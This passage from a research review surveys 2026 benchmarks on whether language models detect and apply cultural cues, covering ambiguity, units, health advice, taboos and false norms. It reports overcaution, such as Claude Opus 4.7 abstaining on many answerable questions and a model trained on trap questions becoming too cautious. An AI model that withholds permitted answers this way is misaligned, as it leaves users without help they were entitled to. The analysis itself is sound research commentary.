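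A model might fail to ask for clarification because it doesn't notice that anything is missing, or because it notices and answers anyway. Su and Cardie's *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) tried to separate these causes with 1,000 general questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. For example, one question about when a television series starts didn't specify Britain or America. They tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised roughly 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous ones. When given the same questions to answer, even the models that asked most often requested clarification only about 5 percent of the time. Adding background documents to the prompt made the models ask even less.

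Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards answers that look helpful, so models learn not to show doubt. This explanation is plausible, but most of the models also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous, so some of what looks like hidden knowledge may just be a tendency to say "ambiguous" when someone raises the possibility.

When a question doesn't specify a country, more recent models sometimes list answers for several. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) put questions such as "What is the emergency phone number?" to 32 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, without naming a country. In languages other than English, 50 percent of responses included the American answer, compared with the 26 percent expected by coincidence, though it was often one of several listed. Asked in Korean for the international dialling code, one model said that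 it depends on the location and listed South Korea, the United States and Canada, and Japan.

The team also compared open models before and after post-training. Post-training made the models list more answers, and those whose lists grew most also showed the largest rise in American answers (a correlation of 0.95). Mor-Lan and colleagues count this as bias towards the United States, and the examples are certainly lopsided. But saying "it depends" and giving a few options also shows variation awareness, and the user gets an answer without first having to answer a clarifying question. The 6.5 percent of responses in which the American answer replaced the local one are a clearer failure.

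A model can also show reflexivity by admitting that it doesn't know. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 1,064 factual questions about local culture, written by native speakers in 11 languages. The table shows the percentages of correct, wrong and non-committal answers for five of the models.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Non-committal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9 | 29.6 | 2.6 |
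| GPT-5.5 | 55.1 | 43.2 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50.4 | 48.0 | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1 | 34.1 | 17.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5 | 21.7 | 38.8 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had almost the same main score in the study, which penalises both errors and abstentions, but DeepSeek was wrong more than twice as often. A model's willingness to admit ignorance therefore seems to depend heavily on its developer's choices, and it can change between versions.

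Caution can also make a model less helpful. Opus 4.7 scored only 11.3 in Chinese and 16.9 in Thai, where Opus 4.6 had scored 43.9 and 51.0. If the newer model's abstentions explain the drop, it gave Chinese and Thai speakers fewer false answers but also less help, much as the octopus would have done by telling the newcomers that their friend wasn't there.

Chen and colleagues also asked models how confident they were. They grouped the answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size:

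calibration error = (n₁ ÷ n) × |accuracy₁ − confidence₁| + (n₂ ÷ n) × |accuracy₂ − confidence₂| + …

If a model states 90 percent confidence in every answer and gets 40 percent right, its error is 50 points. GPT-5.2 did best, with an error of 34.1 points, while Qwen3-Next's was 68.2. When their stated confidence was above 90 percent, most models were right only 20 to 50 percent of the time. These results probably overstate the problem in ordinary use, because the team reviewed questions that were easy for models and revised or replaced some of them. Still, a user can't rely on a confident tone, or even a stated percentage, to tell whether a model's answer about a culture is right.

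Noticing a cultural difference in the middle of a conversation is harder to test. In *CC-Mediation*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six older models ten-turn dialogues between people from different countries and asked them to pick the turn where a mediator should step in. The models chose correctly 11.3 to 35.8 percent of the time, while guessing would have been right about 16.7 percent of the time. Reasoning step by step did not help. After training on similar dialogues, three open models were right more than 91 percent of the time. However, GPT-4o-mini had written all the dialogues, with instructions to start a conflict at a chosen turn. The trained models may have learned to recognize how GPT-4o-mini writes the start of a conflict, which is easier than noticing that a real person has taken offence.

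### Who has to do the explaining

Users would have to answer any extra questions a model asked, so a sensible system would ask only when the expected harm from a wrong guess is greater than the effort of answering. Suppose the effort of answering a question counts as 1 unit and the harm from bad advice counts as 10. If the model guesses a user's norms wrongly 5 percent of the time, the expected harm from guessing is 0.5, and it should answer without asking. If it is wrong 40 percent of the time, the expected harm is 4, and it should ask. In this example, people from cultures less familiar to the model would get all the questions, even though the same rule applies to everyone.

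This is unfair, but removing the questions would make it worse. The second user loses 1 unit by answering a question that resolves the doubt, compared with an expected 4 if the system guesses. She is still worse off than the first user, who loses 0.5, and the gap can close only if the system knows her culture better. Stored facts therefore matter more than the octopus story suggests, because they determine who has to explain themselves. A system could also reduce the burden by remembering her answers or learning norms through repeated interaction.

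Good questions would also help. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), which is about ambiguous requests in general, includes rules under which models should ask only about genuine ambiguities, accept each answer as final, not assume that the best-known interpretation is right, and not ask when there is "a clear conventional default". The last rule works for many requests, but with cultural questions the model may be mistaken about whose convention it is. A model that considers plain speaking the conventional way to refuse would see no reason to ask the niece anything.

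The way a model asks questions can be culturally narrow. In *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025) compared questions that people in 18 countries had posted on Yahoo! Answers with questions that models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote in the role of someone from each country. The models' style varied much less and was closest to that of people in Western countries. The comparison is indirect, because the models were not questioning users and software had translated many of the human questions. Further training narrowed the gap by up to half, and Borah and colleagues report that greater curiosity also helped models adapt to cultural norms.

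People may also dislike personal questions from a company's product. In *Designing for Harm Reduction* (2024), multicultural users considered how voice assistants could recover from misunderstandings. Some found personal remarks odd coming from a corporation. Another, who mixes two languages in his commands, suggested that his assistant could offer to switch to the regional language. He could accept that offer with one word, without describing his background.

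### Saying it and doing it

A model may warn that its advice reflects Western assumptions without changing the advice. Developers could easily train a model to add such a warning to every answer, so the warning proves little. *The Culture Within* (2026), which examines how models respond to claims about local customs, uses separate labels for answers that doubt a claim but still follow it and answers that recommend something else.

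*CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) tested how models gave health advice to simulated users who had revealed their preferences in earlier conversations. Telling GPT-5.2 to first identify the cultural cues and work out how they should affect its advice raised its score only from 0.115 to 0.172 out of 1. Stating the user's norms outright raised it to 0.309. The exact scores are uncertain because GPT-5.2 also did the grading, and it agreed with human annotators only 62 to 64 percent of the time. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) describes a similar gap in a dataset mainly about units of measurement and currency.

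Researchers could test this with the niece's problem by leaving her family history out of the opening message and revealing it only if the model asks. They could then measure whether her answers change the advice and how many questions the model asks before its advice suits her family.

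## Whether models act on cultural cues

The niece told her chatbot that nobody in her family says no to an elder outright. Most people don't explain their background so directly, but they reveal parts of it through a name, a shop they use or a remark about asking their parents first. To adapt, a model has to work out what such a cue suggests and change its answer to fit. Three experiments published between June and November 2026 tested whether models do this with units of measurement, health advice and social meetings.

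### Celsius or Fahrenheit

Units make a good first test because most countries have a fixed convention. People in France may disagree about family, but they expect temperatures in Celsius and prices in euros. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz) relies on such conventions and introduces CAPRI, a dataset of 4,992 short conversations about images, set in Brazil, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Of the conversations, 3,672 end with a question about a temperature, distance, speed, room size or price.

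In one conversation, a customer sends a chatbot a picture of a thermometer marked in Celsius and Fahrenheit, and the chatbot asks for a name and phone number. In the French version, the customer is Antoine and his number is 06 12 34 56 78. In the American version, he is James and his number is (302) 555-0182. The customer then asks what the temperature is. If the thermometer shows 40 °C, the chatbot should tell Antoine "40 °C" and James "104 °F".

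Each conversation has six versions. One is just the final question, and another keeps the conversation but replaces the cues with neutral wording such as "an online platform". Three more contain one cue, two cues, or two cues and the rest of the chat. In the last version, the user says "I am from France". The researchers asked models to name the user's country and, separately, to answer the question. Ideally, an answer would combine the two steps:

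P(y | X) = P(y | X, B₁) × P(B₁ | X) + P(y | X, B₂) × P(B₂ | X) + …

Here X is the conversation, y is a possible answer, and B₁, B₂ and so on are the countries the user might come from. Suppose the cues make France 80 percent likely and the United States 20 percent likely. If the model would use Celsius 95 percent of the time for a French user and 10 percent of the time for an American, it should use Celsius with probability 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.78. Dai and colleagues' system also weights several countries instead of settling on one.

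The researchers tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and six open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, and reported results for the best model in each family. Without cues, these models almost never named the right country, and they chose the correct unit 30 to 60 percent of the time. A single cue raised country accuracy to about 80 percent, but unit accuracy rose much more slowly. With two cues, the models identified nearly every country but still often chose the wrong unit. When users stated their country, the gap between country and unit accuracy narrowed for every family except Llama, which seemed unable to connect countries with their units. The other models had mostly learned the conventions but didn't apply them when they had to infer the country.

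The test may understate the problem, because its prompt told models to customise the answer to the user's "preference and cultural background", an instruction ordinary users don't give. It may also overstate the problem, because models had to answer with a single number and unit, so they couldn't give the temperature in both units, which would be sensible when in doubt. Because most of the ten countries are metric, a model that ignored the user and always answered in metric units and dollars would be right about 74 percent of the time. A score that rises as cues accumulate is therefore better evidence of adaptation than a high score.

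People could usually pick the right units from the cues. Annotators who had lived in the relevant country for at least five of the previous 15 years were right 91 percent of the time, and 75 percent of the time on American conversations the team included as a check. These figures are somewhat inflated because the team excluded annotators who got most of their answers wrong.

The models did better when they reasoned before answering, and best when the prompt told them to infer the user's background first. With that instruction, the larger models chose the right unit about as often as they named the right country. For example, one model identified Zhang Wei as a Chinese name and concluded that the speed should be in kilometres per hour. A software search of the reasoning found this kind of explicit link in 93 percent of cases for Gemma 4 31B, but in only 3 percent for the smallest Gemma. Smaller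 models therefore had trouble making the link even when the prompt told them to.

The models' defaults were also inconsistent. When they saw only the final question and had to guess the user's country, they mostly answered "unknown", but their most common guess was the United States. Qwen 32B guessed it 94 percent of the time. The models' default currency was the dollar, yet their default units were mostly metric. If they had chosen units by imagining a typical user, and that user was American, they should have used Fahrenheit. Miao and colleagues suggest that the dollar default comes from the training text, since "USD" appears about twice as often in a large collection of web text as all the other currencies in the test combined.

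### When an answer changes for no clear reason

The remaining 1,320 conversations have no correct answer. In these, a model chooses, for example, whether a clock shows the afternoon or the evening, or whether a basket holds "some" eggs or "most" of them. People in different countries use such words somewhat differently, so the researchers measured how often a cue changed a model's choice. Stating the country changed 2.6 percent of Qwen 32B's answers, 7.3 percent of Gemma 31B's and 8.6 percent of Gemini's.

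Even these changes may have little to do with culture. With a set of clock pictures, the first cue changed one of Gemini's answers from "evening" to "night" for nine of the ten countries. Because the cue had the same effect for almost every country, the change wasn't cultural flexibility.

Miao and colleagues also suggest that a model's default sometimes matches its developer's country, because Chinese cues changed the answers of Qwen, a Chinese model, less often than American cues did (4.5 versus 6.8 percent). The margin of error was about 4.3 points for each country, so the difference could easily be chance. A low rate might also mean that the model ignored the cue.

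### Health advice for people who follow some norms

CAPRI treats everyone from a country alike, which is reasonable for units but not for most advice. CCBench (Varadarajan et al., July 2026) tests whether models can adapt to people who follow some of their culture's norms and avoid others. It has 60 simulated users, or personas, ten from each of six cultures: Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese.

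The team took the norms from health profiles compiled by Mosaica, a knowledge base on cultures and religions. Each norm depends on one or more values. An Afghan patient's reluctance to ask questions, for instance, depends on respect for authority and on politeness. The team randomly gave each persona +1 (holds it) or −1 (doesn't hold it) for every value, and averaged the values behind each norm:

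norm score = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) ÷ n

A persona who holds both values follows the norm, and one who holds neither avoids it. If a persona holds only one, the average is 0 and the norm isn't graded. This prevents a model from scoring well by guessing the culture and applying all its norms. The method can also produce unlikely personas, because real people's values tend to go together.

GPT-5.2 then wrote 18 past chats between each persona and an assistant. The personas could say "Namaste" or mention that they ate halal food, but the team removed direct statements of where they came from. Some norms showed only in how a persona talked. For example, one persona repeatedly said "yes" to show that they were listening, not that they agreed. The tested models read these chats and answered 52 questions from real health forums for each persona, 3,120 in all.

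For each answer, GPT-5.2 checked a list with one recommendation per norm. If a persona fasted during Ramadan, the list might recommend taking medicine after sunset. The follow rate is the share of recommendations met for norms the persona follows, and the avoid rate is the share met for norms the persona avoids. With the past chats available, GPT-5.2 had a follow rate of 6.5 percent and an avoid rate of 51.7 percent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two:

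score = 2 × 0.065 × 0.517 ÷ (0.065 + 0.517) = 0.115

An ordinary average would be 0.291. The harmonic mean is much lower because a model has to do well on both rates to score high. The table gives both rates, in percent, for models that saw no past chats, models that saw them, and models whose prompt stated the persona's norms instead.

| Model | Follow, no chats | Follow, chats | Follow, norms stated | Avoid, no chats | Avoid, chats | Avoid, norms stated |
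|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 22.2 | 47.3 | 51.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.1 | 4.9 | 26.7 | 38.2 | 45.3 | 39.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 23.7 | 38.2 | 46.0 | 27.7 |
| Llama 90B | 1.8 | 2.6 | 14.5 | 39.7 | 37.9 | 25.5 |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 1.4 | 6.2 | 0.9 | 28.6 | 43.7 | 0.9 |

Qwen often produced long reasoning and no answer when it had extra information, so its results with stated norms mean little.

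The avoid rates are less impressive when compared with the results without chats. GPT-5.2 met 47.3 percent of the recommendations to avoid a practice when it knew nothing about the persona, because a standard answer leaves out most cultural practices. The chats raised its avoid rate by 4.4 points and its follow rate by 3.0. The chats may also have helped less than the published scores imply. GPT-5.2's published score without chats is 0.036, but applying the same formula to its follow and avoid rates gives 0.065.

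The results show that models rarely bring in the practices of these six cultures unprompted. Varadarajan and colleagues interpret the imbalance as a Western default, but an answer that doesn't mention fasting or family elders could be generic rather than Western.

Stating the norms helped with the ones a persona followed, and four of the five models then met 14 to 27 percent of those recommendations. But it lowered the avoid rate for norms the persona did not follow, most sharply for DeepSeek-R1, from 46.0 to 27.7 percent. Perhaps mentioning elders makes a model more likely to discuss them, even when the prompt says that someone does not defer to them.

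The score a good adviser would get is hard to estimate. The average Chinese persona follows or avoids about 16 norms, and the full list of Chinese norms includes avoiding appointments on dates with a 4 in them and being reluctant to donate organs. The team chose questions that GPT-5.2 judged relevant to most norms, but a helpful reply about a skin rash could hardly address all of them. It would also be unsafe for an adviser to go along with some norms, such as stopping prescribed medicine once the symptoms fade. A good answer might explain why the person should finish the course, but whether it earned credit would depend on how GPT-5.2 worded the recommendation.

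The automatic grades may also be only slightly better than chance. On a sample of 50 responses, GPT-5.2's grades matched the human annotators' 62 to 64 percent of the time, while the two annotators agreed with each other 74 percent of the time. GPT-5.2's own answers met about 29 percent of all recommendations, and two graders who each ticked 29 percent of items at random would agree 59 percent of the time. The sample may have had a different share of successes, which would change that chance rate. The large gap between the follow and avoid rates is probably real, but small differences between models may not be.

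The same doubt applies to the comparison between cultures. Models did best with Māori personas, whose chats contained distinctive words and customs, and worst with Afghan personas, with an average score of 0.088. Models also adapted less to personas who followed more norms, but that is almost inevitable given the low follow rates.

### Why guided reasoning helped more with units

Telling a large model to think about the user's background nearly solved the problem in CAPRI, but a similar instruction helped GPT-5.2 only a little in CCBench. This is probably because CCBench requires more reasoning after a model has noticed the cues. In CAPRI, once a model knows that Antoine is French, it can choose the unit using a fact it has seen many times. In CCBench, a model that knows a patient lets her family make decisions still has to decide whether this matters for a question about headaches and, if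 it does, how to change its answer.

The two tests also reward opposite habits. A model does well on CAPRI if it infers a French convention directly from a French name. The same habit would lead to mistakes on CCBench, where knowing a persona's culture isn't enough to tell which norms the persona follows, and it could stereotype users outside a test. Doing well with units is therefore weak evidence that a model will give good advice. The niece's problem is much closer to the health questions, because her relatives may disagree about what their customs require.

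### Avoiding mistakes without adapting

Models do much better on some other tests, partly because those tests score something easier. In *CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 18 models helped simulated users from ten countries in East and Southeast Asia, who revealed their needs over several turns. Each conversation had a list of cultural taboos and safety rules that the models never saw. GPT-5.4 violated nothing on the list in 91.0 percent of conversations, compared with 68.4 percent for the weakest model, Mistral Small.

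In one conversation, a Malaysian Chinese father wants to hold a tea ceremony in a hotel for his child's wedding. The hidden list of things to avoid includes burning incense indoors, but also recommending bribery or false paperwork, which few assistants would suggest to anyone. A generic answer can pass many such checks, and can also meet half of CCBench's recommendations on avoided norms. When Tan and colleagues showed GPT-5 mini the hidden information, the share of conversations without a violation rose by only 5.5 points. GPT-5.4 scored 4.47 out of 5 for harmlessness but 3.58 for helpfulness.

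Models do much worse when a question invites them to break a taboo. In *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,021 taboos from 77 countries and territories. One is giving a green hat to a man in China, where it implies that his wife is unfaithful. They asked models about each taboo directly and also hid it in requests that sounded harmless. For 68.2 percent of the taboos in English, GPT-4o-mini recognised the taboo when asked directly but failed to respect it in the hidden version. It passed both tests for 27.2 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an inappropriate answer to 87.0 percent of the hidden questions.

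The team designed those questions as traps, so ordinary users would see fewer failures. But the failures show that models can make such mistakes even when they know the facts. In English, further training on similar questions and material based on the World Values Survey raised the share of taboos that Qwen3-8B both recognised and respected from 28.9 to 75.3 percent. When He and colleagues trained it on trap questions alone, it became too cautious and answered more of the direct questions wrongly.

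None of these experiments tested the strongest models of late 2026, though they did include GPT-5.4, one of the most capable models tested. Larger models handled units better in CAPRI, so today's best models probably make few mistakes with units. It is less clear that general progress will fix the problems with advice. In CultureConverse, the older and smaller GPT-5 mini was rated as more helpful than GPT-5.4, but GPT-5 mini was also the judge and played the users. Its scores were mostly close to those of human annotators, which makes it less likely that it simply favoured itself but doesn't rule it out.

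### Learning norms from repeated meetings

People often learn unwritten rules by breaking them and noticing that something went wrong. *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (Liu, Reichart and Korhonen, November 2026) gave models a similar chance in 1,264 scenarios set in China, France, Japan, New Zealand and Saudi Arabia. In each, the model has a goal and meets a character who will agree only if the model shows the right manners.

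In one scenario, the tested model must win a freight contract from Stacey Wilson, a logistics director in New Zealand. She is relaxed and jokes a lot, but expects people to be clear about their intentions, appeal to common sense and stop bargaining once they have a deal. She never explains these expectations. If the model is vague because it mistakes her tone for a lack of interest in the details, she turns it down. Gemma 4 31B plays her and then judges the conversation. The tested model gets 1 if it followed every norm, 0 if it missed some, and −1 if it clearly violated one.

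Liu and colleagues ran six small open models, with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters, through 50 scenarios per culture, three times each. They compared the models' normal behaviour with their behaviour under three methods. In the simplest, the model writes one sentence of reasoning about the situation before every reply. With turn-by-turn memory, the model keeps notes on what the other person believes and wants, and can update them after every remark. With reflective memory, the model reviews the transcript and the change in its score after the meeting, then writes down general norms to use next time. The table shows average scores, taken from the second and third meetings for the two memory methods.

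| Model | Normal | Reasoning | Turn-by-turn memory | Reflective memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | −0.06 | −0.13 | −0.02 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.17 | −0.04 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.07 | −0.03 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | −0.13 | −0.10 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | −0.18 | −0.13 | −0.23 | −0.06 |

Reflective memory was the best method for every model, and the larger Qwen3-32B also improved with it, from 0.18 to 0.31. Notes made in the middle of a conversation lowered the scores of both Llama models, perhaps because a single remark is poor evidence of a norm. Most of the improvement came by the second meeting. A third meeting didn't reliably add more, although Gemma 4 E4B kept its gains in a longer run, scoring 0.21 in the first meeting and 0.35 in the fifth.

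Repeating a scenario makes learning easier, because the model can reuse notes from an earlier attempt at the same meeting. So the researchers also tested the notes on new scenarios from the same culture, where the notes raised scores by 0.12 for Gemma 4 E4B and 0.06 for Qwen3-8B. These gains are smaller but more relevant to a chatbot, whose users rarely ask for the same thing three times. A chatbot also wouldn't normally receive a score after each conversation, and the niece might never tell it that her uncle took offence.

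In an additional test, Liu and colleagues rewrote 15 norms to match no real culture, for example by replacing respect for seniors with respect for children. The models therefore couldn't rely on what they had read about any country. Reflective memory raised Gemma 4 E4B's score from −0.42 to −0.03. This is some of the most direct evidence that a model can learn unfamiliar norms from experience, which is part of meta-cultural competence, but the test was tiny and the final score was still mediocre.

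### Writing down a norm and following it

Liu and colleagues also tested whether models failed because they learned the wrong norms or because they didn't apply the right ones. They used software to measure how close in meaning each model's written norms were to the real ones. Within the Gemma and Qwen families, larger and smaller models wrote norms that were about equally close. But the larger Gemma model behaved better than the smaller one, and the researchers conclude that models differ more in how well they use norms than in how well they infer them. The Qwen results don't support this, because Qwen3-8B scored no higher than Qwen3-4B with any method.

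The results by country fit the researchers' conclusion better. The models' notes were closer to the real norms for China than for New Zealand, yet their behavior was best in New Zealand and among the worst in China. New Zealand's casual, direct style may be close to how these models already talk. If so, they could score well there without learning much, just as models in CCBench could give their usual answer and satisfy personas who avoided a norm.

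But closeness in meaning is an indirect measure, and a note can score well just by being on the right topic. For a Japanese meeting, Gemma 4 E4B wrote that respecting the host's pace matters more than being eager to start the discussion. The actual norm was that the host often greets everyone with a short speech before turning to business, so a model could follow its own note and still interrupt the speech.

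Experiments that put the correct norm in the prompt avoid this difficulty. Ki and colleagues gave small models the relevant etiquette rule, and the models still misjudged a third of the stories. In CCBench, the prompt stated which norms a persona followed, and models met at most about a quarter of the recommendations for those norms. CCBench's grading is too rough to show exactly how often models fail to apply a norm they are given, but the failures in both tests fit the point in *The Culture Within* that a model may encode a norm without relying on it.

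## What limits adaptation inside models and training

A model that gives culturally unsuitable advice may never have learned the relevant norm, or may have learned it but failed to use it. Training on more text about a country would help in the first case but do little in the second. Researchers often can't distinguish the two cases from a model's answers alone, so some also examine the numbers the model computes while producing those answers.

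*The Culture Within*, published in October 2026, does this with a test set called CultureLens. Its 9,261 scenarios cover 75 countries and draw on the Cultural Atlas, a collection of country profiles that describe common norms. In one example, set in Indonesia, a guest at a birthday party hands the host a wrapped present, and the host can either open it right away or set it aside. According to the Atlas, people there don't open gifts immediately, so the host should set it aside.

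The researchers tested three open models, Llama 3.1-8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3.5 27B, with eight types of prompt. The simplest contained only the situation and the question. Six others added the country, the true norm, a related value such as not giving offence, or some combination of these. The eighth named the country and stated a false norm, for example that people open gifts as soon as they receive them.

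The models either chose between two options or wrote free-form advice. Two other models judged the advice and agreed with human annotators about 86 percent of the time. The table shows the percentage of choices and of free-form advice that matched the Atlas in five of the eight conditions.

| Information in the prompt | Llama, choice | Llama, advice | Gemma, choice | Gemma, advice | Qwen, choice | Qwen, advice |
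|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9 | 43.7 | 77.8 | 40.4 | 75.9 | 51.9 |
| Country | 75.6 | 58.2 | 83.7 | 63.2 | 87.3 | 74.5 |
| True norm | 85.6 | 76.0 | 97.8 | 77.4 | 95.3 | 82.4 |
| Country and true norm | 93.4 | 92.6 | 98.1 | 93.1 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Country and false norm | 36.0 | 17.6 | 29.1 | 16.2 | 44.0 | 42.9 |

When the prompt named only the country, the models chose the documented behaviour 75.6 to 87.3 percent of the time but recommended it in their own words only 58.2 to 74.5 percent of the time. This looks like unused knowledge, but guessing could explain much of it. If a model knows a share k of the norms and guesses the rest between two options, then

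accuracy = k + (1 − k) ÷ 2

If Llama chose at random between two answers whenever it hadn't learned a norm, its accuracy of 75.6 percent would mean that it had learned 51.2 percent of the norms. The same calculation gives 67.4 percent for Gemma and 74.6 percent for Qwen, which is close to how often their open-ended advice matched the norms. Models don't actually choose at random, so this is only a rough check. Either way, a multiple-choice score makes a model look better than it would in conversation.

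Some of the advice that fell short was incomplete rather than wrong. When asked how someone in Hungary should spend a free weekend, Gemma suggested thermal baths, museums and walks but left out family, which the Atlas puts at the centre of Hungarians' free time.

### The American default inside the models

When the prompt didn't name a country, the models' advice matched the norms of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of the other 70 countries. Naming the country reduced this gap to 7 to 9 points. The researchers read 45 answers that were wrong for other countries, and 44 recommended a specific behaviour that conflicted with the local norm. By default, the models favoured direct, punctual and informal behaviour, so they advised people to use first names and called a 15-minute delay unprofessional.

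The September 2026 study of everyday norms found no such closeness to the United States. The two studies tested different models, and the type of task may also matter. When the CultureLens models chose between options, the gap was at most 11 points, and for Gemma it disappeared. A default may therefore be stronger when a model has to write the advice itself.

To look for the default inside the models, the researchers recorded each model's state, the long list of numbers it has computed at the end of the prompt, just before it starts to answer. They did this with and without the country's name and measured how far the name moved the state:

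shift = |state with country − state without country| ÷ |state without country|

A shift of 0.4 means the state moved by 40 percent of its own length. In all three models, naming the United States caused the smallest shift of any country, between 52 and 73 percent of the average for the 70 countries outside the English-speaking group. When no country is named, the model's state is thus already close to its state for an American scenario. The further a country's name moved the state, the more it tended to improve the advice, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.65.

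All the prompts were in English, though, so the same models might have a different default in Japanese or Arabic.

### How a false norm takes over

Stating a false norm did more damage than giving no cultural information at all. Only 16.2 to 42.9 percent of the free-form advice then matched the real norm. The researchers traced how this happens in several steps.

The first test was whether the outcome was settled before the model wrote anything. A simple classifier, using only the model's state at the end of the prompt, could predict whether the model would give the right advice despite the false norm. Given one case where the model gave the right advice and one where it didn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 79 percent of the time for Llama, 84 percent for Gemma and 92 percent for Qwen, compared with 50 percent by chance.

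Models use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier text as they write. When the researchers blocked attention to the false norm in every layer, the share of correct advice rose from 18.0 to 58.0 percent for Llama and from 14.2 to 66.5 percent for Gemma. The higher figures are almost the same as when the prompt named the country and stated no norm.

Next, they blocked attention in only a few layers at a time. Blocking layers 12 to 15 of Llama's 32 produced 73 percent of the full improvement, and blocking layers 18 to 23 of Gemma's 48 produced 86 percent. Blocking an equal number of later layers had almost no effect. The norm therefore reaches the answer mainly through a narrow band of middle layers. This method doesn't work with Qwen's design, so the researchers overwrote the numbers at the norm's position instead. Overwriting them before the middle layers raised the share of Qwen's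 advice that was correct from 47.0 to 76.5 percent. True norms entered the answer at the same depth as false ones, so the models seem to do little to check whether a norm is true as they process it.

Finally, they separated the scenarios by whether the model had answered correctly when told only the country. In scenarios where it had, blocking the false norm in every layer raised Llama's rate of correct advice from 25.5 to 88.9 percent and Gemma's from 17.6 to 85.7 percent. In the rest, the rates rose only to 13.9 percent for Llama and 25.8 percent for Gemma. In the first group, the models already had the knowledge but the false norm overrode it, so teaching them more about the country would help only with the second group.

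The wording around a false norm also made a large difference. The table shows how often the advice was still correct.

| How the prompt presented the false norm | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| As advice from a guide to local customs | 6.5 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| As a plain statement | 18.0 | 15.2 | 48.0 |
| As hearsay | 30.5 | 45.0 | 86.0 |
| Followed by the user's doubt | 43.2 | 59.5 | 91.0 |

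Many products search for documents and add what they find to the prompt. An outdated travel guide could therefore lead the model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The model would probably give no warning, since most of the mistaken answers followed the false norm without reservation.

But following a stated norm isn't always a mistake. The prompt presented the norm as part of the situation, and Qwen often treated it that way, opening answers with phrases such as "Based on the specific cultural context you provided". A person sitting an exam might do the same. The niece's remark about her family could also be true even if it contradicted the profile of her country. The models were sometimes too sceptical. For countries outside the English-speaking group, they followed a true norm only 61 to 67 percent of the time when it differed from their default and the prompt didn't name the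 country. Qwen called a Saudi way of beckoning rude, then accepted it once the prompt mentioned Saudi Arabia.

### What fine-tuning repaired

One attempted fix was to train the models on example answers for 67 of the countries. When the training prompts named only the country, the models' advice for those countries improved by 4.5 to 11.8 points. But the models also became even more likely to accept false norms. When given one, they gave correct advice only 4.0 to 15.3 percent of the time.

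Another version of the training added prompts with values, true norms and false norms. When a prompt contained a false norm, the example answer corrected it before giving advice. The rate of correct advice on such prompts then rose to between 85.4 and 92.4 percent. The results were just as good for eight countries left out of the training, so the models must have learned a general way of handling claims.

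After the repair, when the prompt stated a true norm, the models' advice matched it 5 to 7 points less often than before any training. The repair also made the models less likely to follow a genuine request from a person in the scenario. When the prompt named only the country, no version's advice matched the true norm more than 79 percent of the time, so gaps in knowledge remained.

The researchers warn that a model trained this way might dismiss someone who describes a real custom of their own community. For instance, it might tell the niece that people in her country do refuse elders. A model can check a claim about a country against what it has learned, but it can't check a statement about one family that way, so developers would have to train models to treat the two kinds of claim differently.

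### Where culture drops out of the training data

Scarce text about a culture is the most obvious reason a model knows little about it. For *The Culture Funnel* (2026), Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues at Cohere's research lab used a language model to label 5.6 million examples from public training datasets. They found cultural content in 65 percent of pretraining documents, 12 percent of prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 18 percent of those for preference training and under 1 percent of those for teaching step-by-step reasoning.

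One reason for the drop is that later training concentrates on mathematics, science and code. Mathematics made up about 42 percent of the fine-tuning prompts, and few of those mentioned anything cultural. But the share that mentioned something cultural also fell within individual subjects. In the humanities and arts, it fell from 88 percent in pretraining to 49 percent in fine-tuning.

The size of the drop is uncertain. Sahu and colleagues labelled whole documents from pretraining but only the prompts from later stages, and a long web page is more likely to mention a festival or a town than a short question is. They also sampled 10,000 documents each from most languages, regardless of how much text each language has, so the 65 percent figure doesn't describe the mixture a model learns from. Human annotators often disagreed about which examples were cultural. But the reasoning data had so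 little cultural content that these problems are unlikely to explain the whole drop.

Adding languages brought in more countries, but the share of cultural content did not keep rising. Coverage was also uneven within languages. Spain accounted for 32 percent of the Spanish-language cultural examples with an identifiable location, while Mexico, which has far more Spanish speakers, accounted for 13 percent.

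The paper's subtitle is "You Can't Align What isn't in the Data", but the team's training experiments suggest that better labelling may help a model use what is already there. Further training of a small multilingual model on only the cultural examples raised its score on an etiquette test by just 0.2 points and lowered its mathematics score by 5 points. In a separate experiment, the team kept all the examples and added labels for features such as cultural content, subject and place, which raised the etiquette score from 65.4 to 73.4 percent. The labels contained no new descriptions of customs, so the model apparently learned more from the text it already had. The labels didn't help on a test of everyday cultural facts, where the score fell by a point, and they can't supply facts that are missing from the data.

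### Who rates the answers

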